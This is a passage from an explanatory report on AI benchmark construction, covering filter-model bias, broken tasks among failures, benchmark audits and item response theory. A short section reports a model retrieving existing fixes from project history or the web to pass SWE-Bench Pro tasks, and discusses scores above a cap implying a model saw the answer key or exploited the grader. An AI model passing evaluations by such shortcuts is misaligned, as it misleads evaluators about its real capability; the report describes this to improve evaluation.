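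C is the covariance between the two models' pass probabilities across the pool. It is zero if the two models' difficulties are unrelated and grows as they share more of them. The table shows three possible newer models on the pool of 1,000 tasks, after the filter model has failed each kept task once.

| Newer model | Whole pool | Kept tasks | Rejected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pass probabilities as the filter model | 50% | 32% | 68% |
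| Equally good overall, with unrelated difficulties | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Better on both kinds of task (0.9 and 0.4) | 65% | 50% | 80% |

Compared with the filter model's recorded 0%, the identical model appears to have gained 32 points and the other two 50 points each. Rerunning the filter model raises the baseline to 32%, which removes the identical model's false gain and reduces the other two models' lead to 18 points. That is close to the third model's real advantage of 15 points, but the second model has no advantage across the whole pool. Their results on the kept tasks look the same, so the difference between them shows only on the rejected tasks.

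Real models usually share many of their difficulties, so the second row is an extreme case. Even when models' failures only partly overlap, selecting tasks that one model failed can decide a ranking. In the earlier comparison, model A passed 14 of 40 tasks and model B passed 20, including 11 that A also passed. If the makers had kept only the 26 tasks that A failed, B would lead 35% to 0%. If they had kept only the 20 that B failed, A would lead 15% to 0%.

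The models used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam scored above zero when they were run again on the finished set. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper in *Nature*, reports 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1. It attributes these scores to randomness in the models and lucky guesses, and warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

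The four scores reflect other effects besides regression toward the mean. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and these could be kept even if one model answered them correctly. If one of the four models had answered each of those correctly during the check, the four would average 6% without any change in their answers. Reviewers also helped question writers refine the questions after the check. The fresh scores are still much better baselines than zero. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, 17 points above o1.

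A model used to filter questions can be at an unfair disadvantage even when it is tested on them again. On the text-only questions, Phan and colleagues report 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.8% for o1. The organisers had already removed exact-answer questions that o1 got right, but they had not used R1 in that check. The gap is small anyway, and it provides no evidence that R1 is the better model.

### A model's own vote can only lower its score

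Li proved that a filter model can't benefit from taking part, even when the makers use several filter models and a threshold, so that no single model decides what stays. Suppose eight models attempt each task, and the makers keep it if fewer than four pass. One model's result matters only when exactly three of the other seven pass. The makers then keep the task if the model fails and drop it if the model passes, because a pass brings the count to four. The model's result can therefore only keep a task it failed or remove one it passed.

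Li compares this with what would happen if an outside model took its seat. The kept set changes only on borderline tasks where the two models' results differ. Let e be the number of tasks that stay only with the original member voting, all of which it failed. Let l be the number that stay only with the outsider voting, all of which the original member passed. Giving up its seat then raises the member's score by

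( e × s + l × (1 − s) ) ÷ n

Here s is the member's score on the set chosen with the outsider, and n is the number of tasks in the set chosen with the member. Neither term can be negative. Suppose a model passes 20 of 100 tasks in a set it helped to choose. If an outsider voting in its place would have replaced five tasks it fails with five it passes, the model would have scored 25%, so its own vote lowered its score by 5 points.

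The proof holds for any panel, threshold and pool of tasks, but only if the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. It establishes the direction of the penalty but not its size. To estimate the size, Li drew random panels from archived results and applied the published threshold rules. On BigCodeBench, a filter model lost 4.07 points on average when the panel had eight models (95% interval 3.71 to 4.37) and 0.39 points when it had 96. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

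On BigCodeBench the penalty was roughly 35 points divided by the number of filter models. On MMLU it fell more slowly as the number of filter models grew. A loss of 4 points could move a model many places on a close leaderboard.

### Other answers and related models

The penalty also affects answers that weren't used to select the tasks. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, one with a detailed description inside the code and one with a shorter instruction in plain language. Li selected tasks using the models' answers to the detailed format, then scored the models on the short one. With eight filter models, those models lost 1.24 points on the short format, compared with about 4 on the answers used for selection. For panels of 4 to 64 models, and with the two formats swapped, between 31% and 34% of the penalty carried over to the format not used for selection.

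About a third of the penalty may come from lasting weaknesses on the kept tasks, and the rest from the particular answers on record. This split is rough because changing the format can change which tasks are hard for a model, so a rerun in the original format might show more than a third of the penalty.

A model can also lose points when related models helped choose the tasks. Li sorted models by name into lines, such as Qwen or Mistral, and kept some models in each line from voting. Some panels had four of their eight members from one line, and others had only one. On the sets chosen by the concentrated panels, the line's non-voting models did 0.66 points worse (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80), relative to models of similar strength from unaffected lines. The effect was detectable in six of the seven lines. It is small, less than a fifth of the penalty for a filter model's own vote, but a larger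 panel doesn't necessarily remove it. On MMLU, large random panels included more models from the same line, and the penalty due to a member's relatives did not shrink along with the penalty due to its own vote.

### When the ranking changes

An earlier study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), found much larger effects from a harsher kind of filter. The researchers tested 18 language models on four sets of questions about inference and common sense. They used one model at a time as the filter, which they called the adversary, to convert each question into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on those numbers and removed the questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly. They repeated this until few questions were easy enough to remove.

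Stronger adversaries generally produced harder sets for every model. On one inference set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. Guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Nearly all models dropped in the ranking, usually by several places, when the adversary came from the same pretrained model, and none rose. Phang and colleagues trained the models they scored separately from the copies that did the filtering, so the drop can't come from reusing the answers recorded during filtering.

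They offer two explanations for the unstable order. The filter may favour some models unfairly, or it may leave questions so hard that many models are partly guessing, so that a few lucky answers move a model several places. The evidence supports both. The order was badly distorted on the two inference sets, where scores were bunched close to chance, while on the two common-sense sets most models stayed well above chance and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher. But guessing alone wouldn't make models fall so consistently when the adversary was a related model.

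Li found the same two patterns in a real benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which retained 6,580 of the original MMLU questions after the filter and a later review. Li compared 75 systems on the retained questions and on the full test. The systems were five of the eight filter models and 70 others not derived from them. Of the 2,775 pairs of systems, 261 changed order. Random subsets with the same number of questions per subject would change the order of only 16 to 39 pairs.

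Most of the extra changes in order involved systems that scored close to chance. The 31 weakest of the systems not derived from filter models scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the retained four-option questions. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range of 1 to 8 that random subsets would give.

The other changes were concentrated in Llama-2, the model family that supplied four of the eight filter models. When Li added 79 systems descended from the filter models, 36 pairs showed a statistically clear reversal. In all 36, the system that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Subject, difficulty and answer key did not explain the changes. Of the 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated system, 315 changed order, compared with the 34 to 44 predicted from random subsets matched on those three features.

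This is good evidence that the retained questions disadvantage the Llama-2 line, but weaker evidence that the filter is responsible. MMLU-Pro's release doesn't show which questions the filter removed and which the later review removed. Li also found that the five filter models with archived results did 1.68 points worse on the retained questions than systems of similar overall accuracy. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the test, which has up to ten options per question, the estimated shortfall was 1.57 points, but about 14% of comparable groups of other systems had one at least as large.

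### The case for filtering

Keeping only the tasks that earlier models failed can reveal differences between models in fewer runs. If two models pass nearly all the tasks in a set, most runs don't help to compare them. Suppose the two models get different results on 2% of the easy tasks in a pool and 30% of the hard ones. Running each model once on 100 easy tasks would give about two tasks that only one model passes, while 100 hard tasks would give about thirty. This saves a lot of time when an agent takes an hour per run. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), a study of how models write code, used only the 148 tasks of BigCodeBench-Hard because models score near the ceiling on the easier tasks and differ more on the hard ones.

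Automatically testing questions on existing models also saves experts time. Without this check, the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam would have had to read many questions that models could already answer. The organisers still put the remaining questions through two rounds of human review, because a model can fail a question that doesn't test advanced knowledge.

Filtering often preserves the order of models reasonably well. Li compared the order of 11,628 pairs of models on BigCodeBench-Hard and on the full set, and 935 pairs switched. Random subsets of the same size, 148 tasks, would switch between 615 and 975 pairs, so most of the reordering is what any subset of that size would produce. Li found no statistically clear reversal, but this is weak evidence by itself because 148 tasks give little power to establish a reversal after correcting for so many pairs.

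The bias matters less when a comparison includes only models newer than the ones used to filter the tasks. No task was kept because these newer models failed it, although relatives of the filter models may still be at a small disadvantage. A chart that ranks the latest model above last year's filter models is misleading, but it is the comparison developers most often make when a benchmark or model is new.

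A set of tasks on which every model scores zero leaves what ZeroBench calls "maximum headroom", but it can't rank models until better ones solve some of the tasks. Filtering out everything that current models can do also leaves in questions with wrong answer keys, since models fail those too.

### Ways to reduce the bias

The minimum remedy is to run the filter models again on the finished set and discard the results used to select the tasks. In the example, this raises the filter model's score from 0% to 32%. It requires only one more evaluation per filter model, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. Several new runs are better if a model's answers vary a lot.

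A rerun corrects for bad luck only if the model's answers can vary between runs. Phan and colleagues evaluated models at temperature zero where they could, which makes answers more repeatable. If the original check used the same setting, a model would tend to repeat its wrong answers, and its rerun score would stay too low. A rerun also can't remove the penalty from keeping tasks that match a model's lasting weaknesses. In the example, an equally good model with unrelated weaknesses still scored 18 points higher after the rerun.

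Choosing tasks with some models and scoring only others removes the own-vote penalty completely. A benchmark's makers could filter with older models and leave them out of the published comparison. But readers usually want to see the strongest existing models, which are also the most effective filters. Li cites Zheng and Yang (2026), who chose questions using models from half of the developers and scored models from the other half. Splitting by developer should also separate many related models, though developers sometimes build on one another's models. Li notes that nobody has tested how much of the effect remains.

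Larger panels reduce the weight of each model's vote, but the rule for keeping tasks has to change as the panel grows. Under a majority rule, makers using a panel of 96 models can keep tasks that 40 of them pass. If all 96 had to fail, the makers would keep only tasks that almost no model can do, and scores would again be near zero. Variety also helps, because related models tend to fail the same tasks. Phang and colleagues suggest using a diverse group of adversaries, but warn that this would raise the cost of their method and would still favour questions on which human annotators disagree. Li found that spreading a panel over more model lines reduced the disadvantage of the line that had dominated it, but did not test whether the resulting ranking was more accurate.

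*ProactiveBench* (2026), a test of models that work with images, used 22 models from 10 families and removed any question that at least six of them answered correctly on the first turn. The paper argues that the filter doesn't depend strictly on this pool and won't affect future models, because all of those will face the same questions. The panel is better than most, but the same questions can still be less fair to some models than to others, because the selection used the answers of these 22 models and not those of future ones. If the pattern from BigCodeBench held here, each of the 22 would lose about 1.6 points on the answers that decided the selection.

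The most informative remedy is to publish the rejected tasks. Anyone can then run a new model on a random sample of them and estimate its score over the whole pool:

pool score = share kept × score on kept tasks + share rejected × score on rejected tasks

In the example, the makers kept half the pool, and two newer models each scored 50% on the kept tasks. On the rejected tasks, the model whose difficulties are unrelated to the filter model's would also score 50%, while the better model would score 80%. Their scores on the whole pool would be 50% and 65%. With forty tasks from each half and one run of each task, the standard error of a pool score is about 5 points. The rejected tasks in the sample would also show whether a newer model has become worse at things the filter model could do, which the kept tasks alone probably would not.

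Publishing the exact rule takes almost no effort. Li recommends that makers name the filter models and their model families, state the threshold and how it treats ties, and release every model's result on every candidate task. They should also say whether any published scores reuse answers from the filtering stage. Even well-documented sets can be unclear on these points. For multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the detailed rule allowed one model to answer correctly. Scale Labs, one of the organisers, states the rule as accuracy no higher than random chance across all models. If one of four models correctly answered a five-option question with an image, accuracy would be 25%, above the 20% expected by chance, so the question would pass the first version of the rule but fail the second.

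## Checking for broken tasks among the failures

Selecting tasks that models fail also selects broken tasks, such as questions with wrong answer keys and programming tasks whose tests reject a correct program or require something the instructions leave out. Even if broken tasks are rare among the candidates, they can make up a large share of the tasks that models fail.

### How 5% becomes 21%, and then 87%

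Suppose 5% of a pool is broken, and a model fails every broken task but passes 80% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, it fails the 50 broken tasks and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so 50 of its 240 failures, or 21%, are broken. In general, Bayes' rule gives

share of failures that are broken = b / ( b + (1 − b)(1 − s) )

Here b is the share of the pool that is broken and s is the model's pass rate on the sound tasks.

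If three such models fail independently, all three fail a sound task 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. That is about 8 of the 950 sound tasks, so 87% of the tasks that all three fail are broken.

The second figure is too high for real models, which tend to fail the same tasks. Suppose each model has a pass probability of 0.95 on four fifths of the sound tasks and 0.2 on the other fifth. The average is still 80%, but the three models now have about 97 failures on sound tasks in common, nearly all from the harder fifth, and the share of broken tasks among their common failures drops to 34%. If the models failed exactly the same sound tasks, the second and third models would add no information and the share would stay at 21%.

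If models always fail broken tasks, the broken share of the tasks that every model fails is b divided by the share of the pool that every model fails, here 5% / 14.7% = 34%. An auditor can estimate b by reviewing a random sample from the pool and get the other share from the models' results, without guessing how much the models' failures overlap.

This matters most for sets built from failures. If a benchmark's makers drew 40 tasks from the common failures in this example, about 14 would be broken. Even if human reviewers then caught half of the broken tasks and rejected no sound ones, 20% of the remaining tasks would be broken.

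It also matters for the last few failures of a strong model. The table shows the share of a model's failures that are broken.

| Pass rate on sound tasks | 2% of tasks broken | 5% broken | 10% broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 80% | 9% | 21% | 36% |
| 95% | 29% | 51% | 69% |
| 99% | 67% | 84% | 92% |

A set with 5% broken tasks may therefore be adequate for evaluating a model that passes half of the sound tasks, but nearly useless for studying what a model still can't do when it passes 99% of them.

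### What reviewers found in Humanity's Last Exam

Every question in Humanity's Last Exam had passed through a filter of this kind, and then human reviewers had a five-minute limit per question. Phan and colleagues report later audits of two samples of 300 questions, in which the expert disagreement rate was 15.4%. The rate was about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counted against a question.

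The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a higher figure from FutureHouse, a research organisation that combined human review with AI analysis. It judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading based on published literature. Different criteria probably explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%, since changing the rule on dissent moved the official figure by 7 points without any new evidence.

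Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts, mostly with master's degrees or doctorates, judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted a question only with positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound. The experts passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

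Some revisions changed only the written solution, which has no effect on scores, so those counts don't mean that 73% of the set was broken. The score changes allow a better estimate. On text-only questions, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the questions whose text or answer had changed. If its score on the rest stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives the same figure for four of the other six models with published results.

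The same results show the enrichment in real data. GPT-5.2 originally passed 33% of all questions but only 14% of those the experts later changed, so the changed questions account for about 34% of its failures and 11% of its passes.

Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions, but its published scores imply only about 24% on the unchanged ones. Selection would produce this pattern, because an easy question can survive a difficulty filter if its answer key is wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also let models propose repairs, so the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say. The unchanged group also includes the uncertain questions, some of which are probably broken.

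### Programming and mathematics

Three software engineers screened each of 1,699 candidate tasks for flaws before OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, limited to 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be seriously flawed.

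In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't give. One task was to add support for Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function named get_annotation that the instructions didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the instructions didn't describe. For example, one set of tests covered three bugs although the instructions described only one.

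The 59.4% is a rate among the audited persistent failures. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. The audit did not cover the remaining 362 tasks.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the set). Five engineers per task, working separately, put the number at 249 (34.1%). The engineers and agents disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the set and the agents in 4.1%.

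The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the 34.1% excludes any broken tasks that the filter missed. Without unflagged tasks for comparison, there is also no way to tell how often the engineers would have judged a sound task to be broken.

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, instead reviewed a random sample of 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with three runs by each of ten model configurations, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the automatic graders misgraded about a third of the runs reviewed. This rate is per run and includes incorrect solutions that passed, so its similarity to OpenAI's figure is partly a coincidence. Thirty tasks is also a small sample. If each task's runs were either all graded correctly or all graded incorrectly, the 95% interval would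 be about 19% to 51%.

Expert mathematicians wrote and peer-reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, but some still contained errors. An early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions, according to the website systems-analysis.ru. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The review covered the whole set, so 42% is the error rate for the full benchmark, not just for the problems models failed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after the corrections, scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar.

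### Scores above the cap

If a share b of tasks rejects every correct solution, a model that solves everything scores 1 − b. The 82 flawed tasks would cap scores on SWE-bench Verified at 83.6%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%, so almost all of the apparent room for improvement was in tasks that might have been unsolvable.

Suppose four of forty mathematics problems have wrong numerical answers in the key, which caps the score of a model that solves every problem correctly at 36. If a model scores 38, it must have received credit for at least two of those four problems. Correct answers to them would have been marked wrong, so the model had most likely seen the key or found a way to exploit the grader.

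Most caps are less strict than this, because a model can pass a broken task by guessing an unstated function name from the project's conventions or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key. Before the revision of Humanity's Last Exam, models passed 8% to 20% of the questions that the experts later changed. A cap also applies only to faults that make correct work fail, whereas tests that accept incomplete work raise scores.

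We can allow for this in SWE-Bench Pro by leaving out the tasks whose main fault was lenient tests. About 170 flagged tasks then remain on the agents' count and 180 on the engineers', which caps the score at 75% to 77%. The best score at the time was 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least 26 tasks that the auditors expected to reject correct solutions. Either some of those tasks were passable or the model had help.

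Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its SWE-Bench Pro passes, according to a company blog post by Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, just under the estimated cap. Passes with retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

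Evaluators can block that route by deleting the later history and cutting off the network, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes, but they can't remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the instructions left out. It had apparently learned about the parameter from the software's release notes.

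### Why reviewing only the failures inflates the corrected score

When evaluators respond to a disappointing result by reading through the failures and dropping the broken tasks, the correction is fair only if two unlikely conditions hold: every fault makes models fail, and reviewers never mistake a sound task for a broken one.

Suppose a model passes 30 of 40 tasks, and reviewers find fault with a fifth of the tasks they read. If they read only the ten failures, they drop two, and the score rises from 75% to 30/38, or 79%. If they read all forty, they also drop six of the passes, and the score stays at 75% (24/32). The 4-point gain in the first case came entirely from reading only the failures. This holds whether the faults were real (such as lenient tests among the passes) or the reviewers were too strict.

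Checking only one model's failures distorts comparisons even more. Models A and B passed 14 and 20 of the same forty tasks, a gap of 15 points. If the same reviewers read only A's 26 failures, they would drop about five tasks as broken, including one or two that B passed, and the gap would shrink to 12 points. If they read only B's 20 failures, the gap would grow to 18 points. A developer who audits only its own model's failures will therefore tend to improve that model's relative score, even if the reviewers are honest.

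Cleaning a benchmark doesn't always raise scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that a leading submission to SWE-bench Verified passed 394 of the 500 original tasks (79%) but only 130 of the 174 that remained after filtering (75%). Chance could explain a drop of that size. Repairing flawed tasks can also help one model more than another. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026), a study of benchmarks for designing computer hardware, found that GPT-4o's results clearly improved after repairs, while Claude 3.7's changed little.

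### How to audit a small set

Reviewers should read every task in a set of forty. On a larger set, they can read every failure and a random sample of the passes, then weight the rate of broken tasks in each group by that group's share of the set. For example, if a model fails 100 of 500 tasks, and reviewers find that 30% of the failures and 5% of the sampled passes are broken, the estimated rate for the whole set is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Reviewers who read only the failures would have found 30 of the roughly 50 broken tasks.

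AI auditors make a full review affordable. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for under $15. People still have to confirm the results, because automated auditors raise many false alarms. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), two models reviewed mathematical statements written for a proof checker. The models caught most of the known errors but also flagged many sound statements.

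Reviewers should judge each task before they see the model's answer or learn whether it passed. A strong model's wrong answer often comes with a persuasive argument, which may make a reviewer doubt a correct answer key. OpenAI's engineers assessed each SWE-Bench Pro task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the model's attempts. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two AI models audited tasks without seeing their pass rates or difficulty. They also had to demonstrate each suspected fault by running code, for instance by writing an alternative fix that failed the tests. Whether that fix followed a reasonable reading of the instructions was still a matter of judgement.

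The criteria should be in writing before the review starts, including how many reviewers must object before a task counts as broken. For each fault, the auditors should record the evidence and how the fault affects scoring, as the system in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) does. The effect matters because some faults, such as a wrong answer key, lower scores, and others, such as a lenient test, raise them.

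Repaired tasks need a second audit. In SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit. After the audit, every model in the comparison has to attempt the repaired tasks again.

The report should give each model's score before and after the changes and list the affected tasks. If reviewers can't settle whether a task is sound, the report should give the score both with and without it. For example, if a model passes 30 of 40 tasks and four of its ten failures are in doubt, its score is 75% with those four tasks and 83% without them. That 8-point difference is larger than the standard error from the choice of tasks, and running the model again won't reduce it.

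## Why a test says little about models that pass almost everything

Suppose all forty tasks are sound and a model passes 38 of them. The textbook standard error of its pass rate is 3.4 percentage points, less than half of model A's 7.5. But its score measures ability much less precisely than A's does, because even a far better model could have passed at most two more tasks. Item response theory, which educational testers have developed since the 1950s, explains this loss of precision and lets an evaluator calculate it.

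### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that place test-takers and tasks on the same scale. A test-taker's position is their ability, θ, and a task's position is its difficulty, b. The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability of a pass as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

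A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes it half the time. The pass rate rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, 95% for three and 98% for four. Each unit multiplies the odds of a pass by e, or about 2.7. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each task, which sets how steeply the pass probability rises with ability:

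p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the Rasch curve when discrimination is 1. With a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above the task's difficulty passes 88% of the time instead of 73%, and a model one unit below passes 12% of the time instead of 27%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted this version to the results of 102 language models on six well-known benchmarks. Estimates of difficulty and discrimination are much less reliable when only a few models have attempted the tasks.

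Both versions assume that one ability explains all the results, which is false when a model has unusual strengths. They also assume that, among models of equal ability, passing one task makes passing another no more likely, which is false when the tasks belong to the same family.

### Where forty tasks measure well

A result helps to locate a model on the scale only if the pass probability changes noticeably with ability. The slope of the curve is a × p(1 − p), and the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives the task's information, which is the precision it contributes:

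information = a² × p(1 − p)

Information adds up over independent tasks, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one over the square root of the total. A task with discrimination a contributes the most information, a²/4, when the model's ability equals the task's difficulty. The table shows this for forty tasks that all have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

| Ability | Expected passes out of 40 | Standard error of the pass rate | Standard error of ability |
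|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 7.9 points | 0.32 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 7.0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 38.1 | 3.4 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 39.3 | 2.1 | 1.19 |

As a model's ability rises, its pass rate varies less by chance, but the curve relating pass rate to ability flattens even faster. A small error in the pass rate therefore produces a large error in the ability estimate. An evaluator would need about 220 tasks of difficulty 0 to reduce the standard error at ability 3 to 0.32.

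The flattening also makes strong models harder to rank. If one model has ability 0 and another has ability 1, the better one scores higher on the forty tasks in about 98% of repetitions. If their abilities are 3 and 4, the better one scores higher in only 66% of repetitions, the two tie in 21%, and the worse one scores higher in 13%.

Adding a few harder tasks makes the estimate of a strong model's ability much more precise. Ten tasks of difficulty 3 contribute 2.5 units of information about a model of ability 3, while the original forty contribute 1.8. Adding the ten reduces the standard error from 0.74 to 0.48. The same reduction would take about 55 more tasks of difficulty 0. The ten hard tasks alone would rank the models of ability 3 and 4 correctly in 81% of repetitions, which is better than the forty easier ones. They would add almost no information about a model of ability 0, because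 it would fail nearly all of them.

Replacing the forty tasks with more discriminating ones of the same difficulty would worsen the ceiling effect. With a discrimination of 2, the standard error would halve to 0.16 for a model of ability 0 but rise to 1.59 for a model of ability 3, because the stronger model would pass nearly every task.

The same arithmetic applies to models that fail almost everything, as models do on many new hard sets. A model of ability −3 passes about two of the forty tasks, and the standard error of its ability estimate is again 0.74. Every model scored zero on ZeroBench at its release. Some easier tasks would have helped to separate the models, just as harder tasks help to separate models that pass almost everything.

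No fixed set of questions can measure all models equally precisely. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model whose ability rose steadily from −7 to 7 during training, and calculated how much information each question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, gave about that ability. The most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end.

### A perfect score has no best estimate

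The usual way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which picks the ability that makes the observed results most probable. On the forty tasks of difficulty 0, it gives 2.94 for a model that passes 38 and 3.66 for one that passes 39. The method fails for a model that passes all forty, because a higher ability always makes that result more probable. The probability of a perfect score is 14% at ability 3, 48% at 4, 76% at 5 and 91% at 6. The estimate is therefore infinite, and after forty failures it is minus infinity.

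A perfect score gives an infinite estimate of ability, so analysts who need a finite number have to add an assumption. One convention is to treat the test-taker as having narrowly missed a perfect score. For a 25-question test, Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, replaced the infinite estimates for scores of 25 and 0 with the estimates for 24.7 and 0.3.

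Another option is to use a prior on ability, usually a normal curve centred on the average test-taker. The analyst reports the ability that is most probable given both the prior and the results, as Hofmann and colleagues do. Very high abilities are improbable under the prior, so the estimate stays finite.

The third common method comes from Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, and was designed to correct a bias. Maximum likelihood tends to put good test-takers too high and weak ones too low. Warm's correction to the estimate is approximately

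J / (2I²)

where I is the total information and, in the Rasch model, J is the sum of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) over the tasks. J is negative for a model that passes most tasks, so the correction lowers its estimate. Linacre found that the correction worked well but rarely mattered for imperfect scores. The largest bias was 0.23 units, less than half the typical standard error. In its full form, which adjusts the likelihood itself, the method also solves the problem of perfect scores. Magis and Verhelst (2016), in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability*, proved that it gives a finite estimate for any set of questions and any pattern of answers.

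For tasks of equal difficulty, Warm's method amounts to adding half a pass and half a failure to the results. The methods give very different answers for the same forty passes:

| Method | Estimated ability after 40 passes out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Infinite |
| Counting the score as 39.7 | 4.89 |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | 4.39 |
| Normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 | 3.73 |
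| Normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 2.65 |

The results are identical in every row, so the estimates differ only because the methods do. A narrower prior also makes the estimate look more precise, with a standard error of about 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the wider prior. Warm's method doesn't require an assumption about the typical test-taker, but its estimate for a perfect score depends heavily on the length of the test. The estimate would be 3.04 for ten passes out of ten and 6.69 for 400 out of 400, even if the same model had taken both tests.

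The forty passes set a one-sided 95% lower limit of 92.8% on the pass probability, which corresponds to an ability of 2.55. They set no upper limit, and anyone who reports a single number for a perfect score should also report that. METR's estimates for the strongest agents have upper limits far above the estimates themselves for much the same reason.

Broken tasks can hide the problem by preventing perfect scores. If they cap the score at 38, a model that solves every working task gets a maximum likelihood ability estimate of 2.94, with a finite standard error. A model with twice that ability would get the same estimate.

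### Five points at 50% and five points at 94%

How much ability a model must gain to raise its pass rate by five percentage points depends on its starting pass rate. If all tasks are equally difficult and have discrimination 1, going from 50% to 55% requires an increase of 0.20 units of ability. Going from 90% to 95% requires 0.75 units, and going from 94% to 99% requires 1.84.

Suppose one developer improves a model from ability 0 to 1, and another improves a model from 3 to 4. On tasks of difficulty 0, the first model gains 23 points and the second gains 3. On tasks of difficulty 3, the first gains 7 and the second gains 23. Each set of tasks makes a different developer look more successful, although both models improved by one unit. Scores that level off near 100% are therefore poor evidence that progress has slowed.

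The unit of ability is also partly a convention. It comes from assuming that pass probabilities follow a logistic curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. An analyst can check the curve against results in the middle of the scale, but near the ceiling there are too few failures to check it well.

Scores near a test's maximum can also hide large differences between models on other tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares three models on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and on a task from its own benchmark that requires formal proofs.

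| | MATH 500 | Proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The gap between the best and worst of the three models is 3.9 points on MATH 500 and 59 on proof writing. The ceiling probably explains only part of this difference. If the problems in each set were equally difficult, with a discrimination of 1, the scores would put the models 0.4 units apart on MATH 500 and 3.4 units apart on proof writing. If both sets measured a single ability, those distances should be about the same. A mixture of very easy and very hard problems in MATH 500 could explain some of the discrepancy, but DeepSeek 3.1 also scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH 500 and 45 points lower on proof writing. Proof writing evidently requires an ability that MATH 500 barely tests.

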